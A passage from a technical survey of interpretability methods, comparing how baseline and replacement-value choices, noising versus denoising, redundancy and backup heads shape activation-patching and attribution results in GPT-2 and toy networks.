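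In the two small networks, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) both give 1/2 to each input, although A is a but-for cause only in the network that needs both inputs. One more run with A set to 0 would tell the networks apart. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the practical question first and then testing the model on it directly.

### Practice in 2026

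In a recent review of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist to make researchers specify what their scores mean by reporting choices such as the value function and baseline. This reporting is necessary because software sets some of these choices by default. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation for any model, uses the marginal version by default, while the version for decision trees offers either marginal averages or averages that follow the splits in each tree.

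In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three things a score of zero could mean: that the model's formula does not contain the feature, that the feature adds no information to the other features, or that intervening on it in the world would not change the outcome. If f = x₁ and x₁ = x₂, only x₂ is irrelevant in the first sense, but both features are irrelevant in the second, since they give the same information. Raskutti and colleagues advise against substituting one method for another, or ranking them on a benchmark, unless both are known to target the same kind of irrelevance.

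It is less clear whether the choice affects the decisions people make. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, deciding each time whether the case was risky. The display was the same for every version, and some reviews included no explanation.

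No version reliably improved accuracy. Three versions, including the conditional one and one with a fixed baseline of average values, clearly raised participants' confidence. With these, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 times the odds without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations will make people trust a model more without helping them judge it. The study covered only tabular data, so the results may not extend to images or text.

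Standard automatic tests did not predict which explanations people would find clear. One such test removes features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The all-zeros baseline did best on this test, but participants found its explanations the least clear of the eight.

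## Replacement values in activation patching

Interventions inside the network also require a choice of baseline, which is harder to judge there. People can look at a baseline image or loan form and decide whether it is a sensible comparison, but an attention head's output is a vector of numbers with no obvious neutral setting.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. Some researchers use one of these names only for patching with a particular replacement value, and others use it for the whole technique, so a reader usually has to check the methods section to find out which replacement value was used.

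### Six replacement values

The table shows six common replacements for both inputs of the toy network, Y = min(1, A + B), with A = B = 1. The reference data are the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), all equally frequent.

| Replacement | What the researcher writes in | What the actual value is compared with | Y when both inputs are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No output from the component | 0 |
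| Mean | The average over reference inputs | A typical level, the same for every input | 1 |
| Resampled | The value on a randomly drawn reference input | Whatever the component does on other inputs | 0 in a quarter of draws, otherwise 1 |
| Gaussian noise | The value after adding random noise to the input | The component's response to a damaged input | Any value up to 1 |
| Paired counterfactual prompt | The value on one chosen alternative input | The component's response to a specific change | 0 if the alternative is (0, 0), 1 if it is (0, 1) |
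| Loss-minimising constant | The constant that keeps the network's error lowest | The best the network can do without information from the component | 0.75 |

Replacing both inputs with 0 changes Y from 1 to 0, but replacing both with their average, 0.5, leaves Y at 1. A researcher who used zeros could report that the inputs jointly caused the output, while one who used the average could report that they made no difference. Both would be correct, because each compares the original inputs with a different replacement.

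Mean and resampled values come from the same data but can give different results. The output at the average input is 1, while the average output over resampled inputs is 0.75. They differ because min(1, A + B) has a bend. The difference disappears when the hidden unit H is replaced instead, because Y = 1 − H is a straight line. H averages 0.25 over the four inputs, and setting it to 0.25 also gives Y = 0.75.

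Suppose the researcher replaces only A and leaves B at 1. Zero, the mean, a resampled value and a counterfactual value all lie between 0 and 1, so Y stays at 1 each time. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.5, three times that of A, A falls below 0 in about a quarter of draws, and Y then falls below 1. The noise therefore makes A look like a cause by giving it negative values that it never has in the data.

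The replacement value also determines how much of a language model's task the researcher takes for granted. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resampled values delete only information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt calls for a name, these values still carry the information that the next word should be a name, while zero removes it. Miller et al. suggest using zero if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and the mean if it should include only the mechanism that picks the right name.

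### Two counterfactual prompts for one task

A researcher who uses counterfactual prompts still has to choose which one. Two are common for the sample IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Prompt | Repeated name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | John | Mary |
| Three new names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol | None | None |
| The same two names, swapped | Mary | John |

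Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the original prompts, replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on the alternative prompt, and ranked all 144 heads by how much the logit difference fell. When the alternative prompt used three new names, induction head 5.5 ranked second, with a fall of 1.08, and the other three induction heads ranked 8th, 9th and 22nd. When it used swapped names, all four ranked outside the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads would therefore include the induction heads only when patching from prompts with new names.

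Induction heads help signal that "John" has appeared before. No name repeats in the prompt with three new names, so patching in a head's output from that prompt removes the signal. In the swapped prompt a name still repeats, so a head that signals repetition can behave much as it does on the original.

Both rankings are correct. The activity of head 5.5 mattered a great deal compared with its activity when no name repeats, and much less compared with its activity when the other name repeats. Someone studying how the model notices repetition needs the first comparison, but the second could be reasonable for studying how the model chooses between two names when one of them repeats. Using three new names is an imperfect test of repetition because it also changes who the people are. Replacing only the second "John" with a new name would be a narrower change.

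Whether patching finds the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, also depends on which words the researcher changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed the second "John" in one experiment and missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the first mentions of the two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Their explanation is that replacing the second "John" with "Mary" traces which name is the answer or where it is, whereas changing the names in place traces where the model handles the names themselves.

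Researchers now sometimes use more than one counterfactual. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions, where a model has to choose an option and then output the letter attached to it. One counterfactual changes the correct letter and another changes the correct content. A component that only evaluates the options should respond to the change in content but not to the change in letter, so using both counterfactuals can separate two steps that a single one would mix together.

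### Gaussian noise against swapped names

Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping words with adding Gaussian noise, which earlier researchers had done to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. The noise is added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and has three times their standard deviation. These experiments measure denoising effects.

The experiment on factual recall used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a swapped subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. A researcher using noise would therefore have good reason to say that the middle layers recall the fact, while one using swaps would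 have much less.

In GPT-J, another language model, swaps produced a more concentrated effect than noise on some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

On IOI, they counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. This table gives the results when the outcome is the probability of the correct name. It leaves out the heads that Wang and colleagues called fuzzy members of their groups.

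| Group | Detected with a swapped name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Neither method comes close to the full circuit, which supports Vaidyanathan and colleagues' view that the manual search was important.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occurred in training. On ordinary prompts, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the name moves this attention to the new answer without changing the pattern. With noise, the name movers split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21), as if the mechanism had partly stopped working.

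A repair experiment also favours name swaps over noise. Restoring the original outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which influence the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although this duplicate-token head helps on ordinary prompts. Its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappears when the second is noisy. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task, but it is specific enough to justify preferring swaps when a suitable one exists. Noise remains an option when no similar word has the same number of tokens.

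### What the outcome measure can miss

The same study shows how a replacement value can interact with the choice of outcome. A negative name mover lowers the score of the correct name, so restoring it should reduce that name's probability. But after a name swap, the probability of "Mary" averages only 0.03, so the average fall cannot exceed 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 went undetected because restoring it lowered the probability by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027.

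With three new names, the probability of "Mary" drops to 0.0005. Patching can barely lower it further, so this measure detects neither negative name mover. The logit difference can go below zero, so it still detects both. It also ignores a head that raises the logits of all names equally, since such a head doesn't favor one name over another. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference over probability. They consider KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with the original one, a reasonable alternative.

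The choice of measure also affects results about facts. With noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the total at its middle tokens when the outcome was probability, but 0.77 times when it was logit difference. The claim that the last token matters most therefore holds for probability but not for logit difference.

### Six choices in scoring a circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they score a circuit by replacing activations:

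- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace a unit's output everywhere, only along one connection, or only along one whole path from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to replace it at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

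They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with averages at specific token positions. Replacing individual connections gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%, which means the circuit alone produced a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the full model did. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

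Scores also rose steadily as more prompts went into the average, and they were higher when the researcher calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by another. Scores for individual prompts varied enormously. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing on many of the prompts.

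Miller and colleagues show that tests of a circuit can disagree even when the network's algorithm is known, so the disagreement isn't just a matter of some tests being worse than others. Their example uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same on every input. Resampling leaves the positions unchanged, so the connection appears to do nothing, but replacing them with zero removes them and makes the connection appear essential.

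Earlier researchers had treated the zero version as the correct circuit and graded three automatic search methods against it. The methods seemed to make mistakes, but all three use or approximate resampling. When Miller and colleagues adapted them to score connections and graded them against the resampling version, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The program was known, so the disagreement was about whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. Researchers who use the same benchmark therefore also need to use the same replacement value.

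### The constant that does the least damage

Zero and the mean are both constants, and neither is guaranteed to be a good replacement value. A component may seem important only because the constant that replaces its output disrupts the rest of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss. They argue that this is, in a certain sense, the canonical way to measure a component's importance.

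For example, suppose we replace both input values in each of the toy network's four reference inputs and measure the squared error in Y. The correct outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1.

| Replacement for (A, B) | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random reference input | 0 or 1 | 0.375 |
| Mean, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Any pair that adds up to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

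The last row is optimal because 0.75 is the average of the correct outputs. No other constant can do better, and neither can a random value drawn independently of the input, because its expected error is an average of the errors from constants. The optimal error measures what the network loses without information from the component, excluding the extra damage from a badly chosen value. Using zero instead of the optimal value makes the inputs look four times as important.

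Li and Janson report that optimal ablation finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. They also use it to locate factual recall. The method still depends on the prompts, because the best constant for one collection of text may be poor for another. In the toy network, if (0, 0) became very rare, a constant output close to 1 would be nearly perfect, and the inputs would seem to matter very little. There may also be more than one best constant, since (0.75, 0) and (0.375, 0.375) do equally well. A best constant may also be a value that no input produces.

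### Zero against mean, and controls of equal size

Work from 2023 and 2024 showed that the choice of replacement value can change a result. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested how often it does and added controls for damage that any intervention would cause.

Li and Subramani repeated their circuit-removal experiments with averages in place of zeros. For circuits of heads and whole MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

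This is reassuring for the question Li and Subramani asked, but it doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, who replaced everything outside the circuit instead of the circuit itself. Li and Subramani also selected the circuits once, using the same pairs of original and altered prompts, and varied only the value used to remove them. The agreement they found therefore concerns the effect of removing a given list of components. It doesn't show whether a different counterfactual prompt would have produced the same list, which is where the two IOI rankings diverged.

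The control was to remove a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit. With one selection method, removing the circuits of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by a margin of 56% of the original accuracy. With the other method, the margin was only 11%. Without the control, a reader could not tell how much of the drop in accuracy was due to losing these particular components.

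Comparing against a random set of components controls for how many the researcher removes, but not for how far each replacement moves the activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) controls for that distance in image classifiers. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a vector to the residual stream. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed.

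In the toy network, setting both inputs to 0 adds (−1, −1) to them. Shuffling these two numbers changes nothing because they are equal, but we can flip the sign of the second. Kousar and Zia also tried flipping signs. Adding (−1, +1) moves the inputs just as far, to (0, 2), but Y stays at 1. The effect of setting the inputs to 0 therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

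In MambaVision, which combines attention and Mamba layers, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage. Over 50,000 images, mean ablation of a single block in the smallest version lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The average difference between real and shuffled damage was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect a difference.

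Ablating MambaVision's blocks also does little damage, which limits how large any difference can be. Relative to the damage, the difference in accuracy was about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. The safest conclusion is that a ranking of MambaVision's blocks by mean ablation would mostly reflect which places in the network are sensitive to disturbance, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a ranking of what the blocks compute.

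### Activations that no input produces

A more basic problem is that several of these replacements can put a component in a state that no input produces. Suppose a component's activations always lie on a circle. Mean ablation replaces them with the centre, which is not on the circle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues' averages over three-name prompts have this problem. If later parts of the network respond oddly to such a state, the measured effect may have little to do with how the network normally works.

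Even when every value comes from a real run, patching can produce a combination that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider activations that fill a disc of radius r. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2r from the centre. They prove that patching enough pairs of inputs always produces such combinations unless the natural activations fill a box lined up with the axes.

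They also measured the problem in three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. In all three, patched activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other.

A state that never occurs on real inputs may do no harm. In the toy network with inputs of 0 and 1, (A, B) = (1.5, 0.5) never occurs, but A + B is still 2, so H and Y don't change. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. They add that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the output can still alter the steps in between, and so undermine a claim about those steps.

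To show how harm arises, they built a small network that gives an input a positive score if it belongs to class A and 0 if it belongs to class B. The score is the sum of three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The class A activations (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. The class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. No natural input turns on u₃.

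A common way to change B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes class with a score of 0.5, but the whole score comes from u₃, which plays no part in recognizing real members of class A. The second B activation also changes class, but through u₁, which the model does use to recognize real members. The output looks right in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the hidden units.

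The side effects can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the patched activation with u₃ turned on still gives A in most contexts. But it gives C when another signal is between 0.75 and 1, values that would not normally lead to C. A researcher who tested only one context would miss this.

As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues consider moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In their example, the score then falls to 0, and they take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, and the network does not assign that average to class A either. The correction also removes the effect that went through u₁. As in the circle example,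 a mixture of natural activations may not produce natural behaviour.

Grant and colleagues mainly propose a training penalty for distributed alignment search that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same values of the high-level variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tests, training with the penalty alone produced maps that worked better on classes left out of training. They do not present the penalty as a full solution, since a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden unit. The target is also an average of natural activations, so it can be unnatural if those activations lie on a curve.

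A defender of off-distribution patching can reply that a network's equations apply even to states that never occur, and that some questions can be answered only in those states. Suppose A and B always agree in the data. Then min(1, A + B) and min(1, 2A) give the same output on every natural input, although the second ignores B. To find out whether the network uses B, a researcher has to create a state where A and B disagree, for example by setting A to 0 and leaving B at 1.

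Some practical questions are about unnatural states. An engineer who plans to shrink a model by deleting a head needs to know what happens when the head outputs zero, even if that is unusual in the intact model. Grant and colleagues accept that a researcher may want to leave the natural range, for instance to check that later layers ignore some direction.

The reply is weaker for claims about what happened on an ordinary run. Turning on u₃ changes the class, so u₃ can affect the output, but it did not contribute to the score of any natural input. For such claims, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also suggest checking whether the patch switches on units that are normally off.

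The library in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) automates part of this for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It measures how far each patched activation is from the usual distribution. If the activation is far away, the library labels the divergence harmless when the patch has a small effect and pernicious when it has a large one. The distance is useful, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to harm. In Grant and colleagues' example, the misleading patch gave a score of 0.5, the same as a genuine member of class A. A side effect that appears only in another context would look harmless in this one.

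## The state of the other components: interactions and backups

After choosing a component and a replacement value, a researcher must also choose what the rest of the network does during the comparison. In the toy network Y = min(1, A + B), changing A from 1 to 0 has no effect on Y if B is 1, but changes Y from 1 to 0 if B is 0. In patching experiments, the researcher usually makes this choice by selecting the input the model runs on. They can replace one component during a run on the original input (noising) or restore one component during a run on the baseline input (denoising).

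### Noising, denoising and interaction

Comparing the two methods requires four outputs. Let Y(c, r) be the output when the component has its value from input c and the rest of the network runs on input r, where c and r are each either 1 (the original input) or 0 (the baseline). Components after the patched one are still computed as usual, so the patch can change their values.

- noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)
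- denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much the component's effect depends on which input the rest of the network is processing. The table gives all three quantities for A = B = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| Output | Component | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
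| min(1, A + B) | A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| min(1, A + B) | H | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, A + B − 1) | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For A in the toy network, the equation is 0 = 1 − 1. A is enough to produce the output when B is off and adds nothing when B is on. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects, which is why the toy network and the one that needs both inputs have the same Shapley scores.

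The names for these quantities often cause confusion. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". Judea Pearl, who proposed the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for the denoising effect. A's natural indirect effect in the toy network is therefore 0 in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' terminology and 1 in Pearl's.

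In a transformer, every component has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information from earlier layers around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged, or if their effects on the output add. Otherwise, the size of the interaction is at most the change in the component, times the change in the bypass, times the maximum curvature of the later computation. The toy network's interaction comes from the bend at A + B = 1. With a baseline of 0.5 for both inputs, A + B doesn't fall below 1 in any of the four runs, so the interaction is zero.

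They also measured interactions in 129 small transformers compiled from known programs with Tracr. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. A search method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on this kind of benchmark and still fail on a trained language model.

### Redundant causes

Noising one input at a time gives both A and B a score of zero in the toy network. Mueller argues that interpretability research systematically misses causes in this way because redundancy is common in neural networks. Suppose either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum on its own. Removing one of them barely changes the third, so a search that tests neurons individually misses both. The two neurons may have different functions. One might detect geography terms and the other political terms, but on a narrow set of prompts they could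 have much the same effect on a neuron that predicts country names.

Effects in neural networks are graded, so a partly redundant component should still have a small effect. Mueller argues that researchers can miss such a component anyway, because they usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold. For example, if Y = min(1, 0.6A + 0.6B) and A = B = 1, setting either input to 0 lowers Y by 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, neither input counts as a cause, although setting both to 0 lowers Y by 1. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components can bias the results, because some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others.

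He concedes that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

Later work found extensive redundancy in larger models. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scaled each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then trained the gates, but not the model's weights, to improve performance on a task. They repeated this training ten times per task with different random seeds. On a syntax task, 68% to 73% of heads supported performance in at least one run, but at most 1.5% did so in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% did so in all ten.

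Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task. This does not quite establish overdetermination, which requires several of these sets to operate at the same time on an ordinary run. Turning some heads down may have activated others that are normally inactive.

Mueller recommends testing components in both directions and keeping those that matter in either. In the toy network, denoising finds both A and B. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop this idea by sorting a circuit's connections into three kinds of logic gate.

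| Gate | Example | Found by noising? | Found by denoising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, A + B − 1) | Yes | Not completely |
| OR | min(1, A + B) | Not completely | Yes |
| ADDER | A + B | Yes | Yes |

"Not completely" refers to searches that find one of a gate's connections but miss the others. Suppose a search noises the toy network's inputs one at a time, setting each to 0 and leaving it there if the output Y does not change. If the search starts with A, Y does not change, so it discards A. Setting B to 0 then changes Y, so it keeps B. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. The order of the search therefore determines which input the researcher reports as the cause.

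Chen and colleagues ran existing search methods on GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. On the IOI task, OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same role, while AND gates typically joined connections from heads with different roles. The combined search was also more consistent between runs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, it reduced the average difference between two runs by about 22 connections with a greedy search and about 90 with a method that learns which connections to keep.

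The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections end up labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the circuits about equal in size. They also acknowledge that the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone. The combined circuits are more complete, though, since removing one does more damage to the model's performance. Someone who only needs a small set of components that can do the task has little reason to run the second search.

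### How far the two rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average noising effect and by its average denoising effect, then compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the baseline prompt changes one word from singular to plural or the reverse. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the baseline swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. Both IOI comparisons used the same task and model, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 must come from the baseline.

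The correlations on some tasks were even lower in larger models. The correlation was 0.15 on IOI with three new names in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence about a war or other event with a year after the one in which the event began. On these tasks, the direction of patching largely determines which heads a researcher will call important.

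The rankings differ in the IOI circuit. This table gives average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small over 1,000 prompt pairs, with three new names in the baseline.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
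| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because replacing its output on an ordinary prompt makes the model favour "Mary" slightly more. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that head 9.6, one of the main heads copying "Mary" to the output, was harming performance.

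Noising also gives low ranks to the four backup heads that resemble name movers. They rank between 15th and 128th by noising, but between 4th and 12th by denoising. Denoising misses most of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which help detect the repeated name and pass the signal on. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by denoising. Restoring one of these heads in a run on three different names has little effect, for the same reason that A alone has no effect in max(0, A + B − 1).

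These figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. A head's average rank is therefore weak evidence for a claim about an actual cause, which depends on what the head did on a particular prompt.

Scores for single heads also do not predict the effect of replacing many heads at once. Replacing all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, replacing every head lowered it less than replacing only the circuit.

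The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact and do harm when it is missing. Replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 with the circuit intact and raised it by 1.08 with the circuit missing. So whether these heads "support the right answer" depends on the state of the 26 heads in the circuit.

### Backup heads as preemption

Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of a language model can compensate for the loss of an earlier attention layer. They called this self-repair the Hydra effect. Mueller treats self-repair, including the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, as a case of preemption. In the standard example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken.

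The preemption network described earlier, with P = max(0, A), Q = max(0, B − P) and output P + Q, has the same structure. At A = B = 1, replacing P with 0 makes Q rise from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1.

| Unit | Noising | Denoising | Noising after P has been removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, the primary | 0 | 1 | – |
| Q, the backup | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing in both directions finds P but not Q. Mueller is right that simple ablation would miss the backup until the primary component was gone. He also says it would find the primary, but that is true only if the backup does not fully compensate. In this network the backup compensates fully, so noising finds neither.

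In GPT-2 small, compensation for removed name mover heads is nearly complete. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, suppose the preemption network had a third unit that always outputs 0 and whose value is added to the output. On the original input, this unit and Q would have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect. They would differ only after P is removed, when removing Q lowers the output and removing the third unit has no effect.

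Conditional co-ablation makes this comparison for every head. The researcher chooses a primary set of heads, measures each remaining head's effect with that set present and again with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. Gong and colleagues used the name movers as the primary set and compared the resulting ranking with the eight backups Wang and colleagues had listed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94.1% figure dropped to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

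This test favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the backups by measuring their effect after removing the name movers. In a second, more independent experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused part of the repair. Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest on conditional growth gave a larger fall of 0.90.

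Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 12 further tests, Gong and colleagues compared the rankings with each head's measured contribution to repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. The method also has to start from a primary set, which noising may not provide. Denoising would have worked here, since it ranks the three name movers highest.

Two kinds of intervention can give different results even when the network has not repaired itself. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs cases in which patching any single component flips the decision but deleting any single component does not. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two components is positive. On one input both are −0.5, and on another both are 1. On the first input, deleting one component gives a sum of −0.5, which is still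 "no", while patching in its value from the second input gives 0.5, which is "yes". Neither component compensates for the other. The results differ because deletion replaces −0.5 with 0, while patching replaces it with 1.

### Pinning downstream components as witnesses

Freezing the backups is closely related to the modified definition of actual causation, in which a set of other variables, called the witness, is held at its actual values. In the preemption network, setting P to 0 while holding Q at 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which reveals the full effect of P that noising alone concealed. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method for finding circuits. The method noises a set of components, pins some downstream components to their values from the original run, and lets the rest respond.

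Researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, so the method averages over many randomly drawn sets, an idea borrowed from Urbaniak and colleagues. In the preemption network, if Q is pinned in half the draws, P's average effect is 1/2.

Urbaniak and colleagues warn that averaging over many witnesses can hide an effect that only one of them reveals. Suppose a component's effect appeared only when eight particular backups were all pinned, and each had an independent 50% chance of being pinned. The effect would appear in one draw out of 256, so the average would be close to zero even though the component was an actual cause.

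In the IOI circuit, averaging over witnesses reverses the ranking of the two groups.

| Group | Noising effect without witnesses | Average with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

*Slaying the Hydra* attributes the reversal to the backups, which hide the name movers' role unless the backups are kept from compensating. But the components downstream of the name movers also include the negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary". At least one of these heads seems to matter a great deal. In measurements by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, removing head 10.7 from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it after the name movers are gone lowers the difference by 0.27. Pinning heads like this one may account for part of the name movers' gain.

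Pinning does not help with overdetermination. In the toy network, B is not downstream of A, and a researcher sees an effect only by noising both inputs together. The method therefore also samples component sets of different sizes. To find the sets worth testing, it gradually favours components from sets with large effects.

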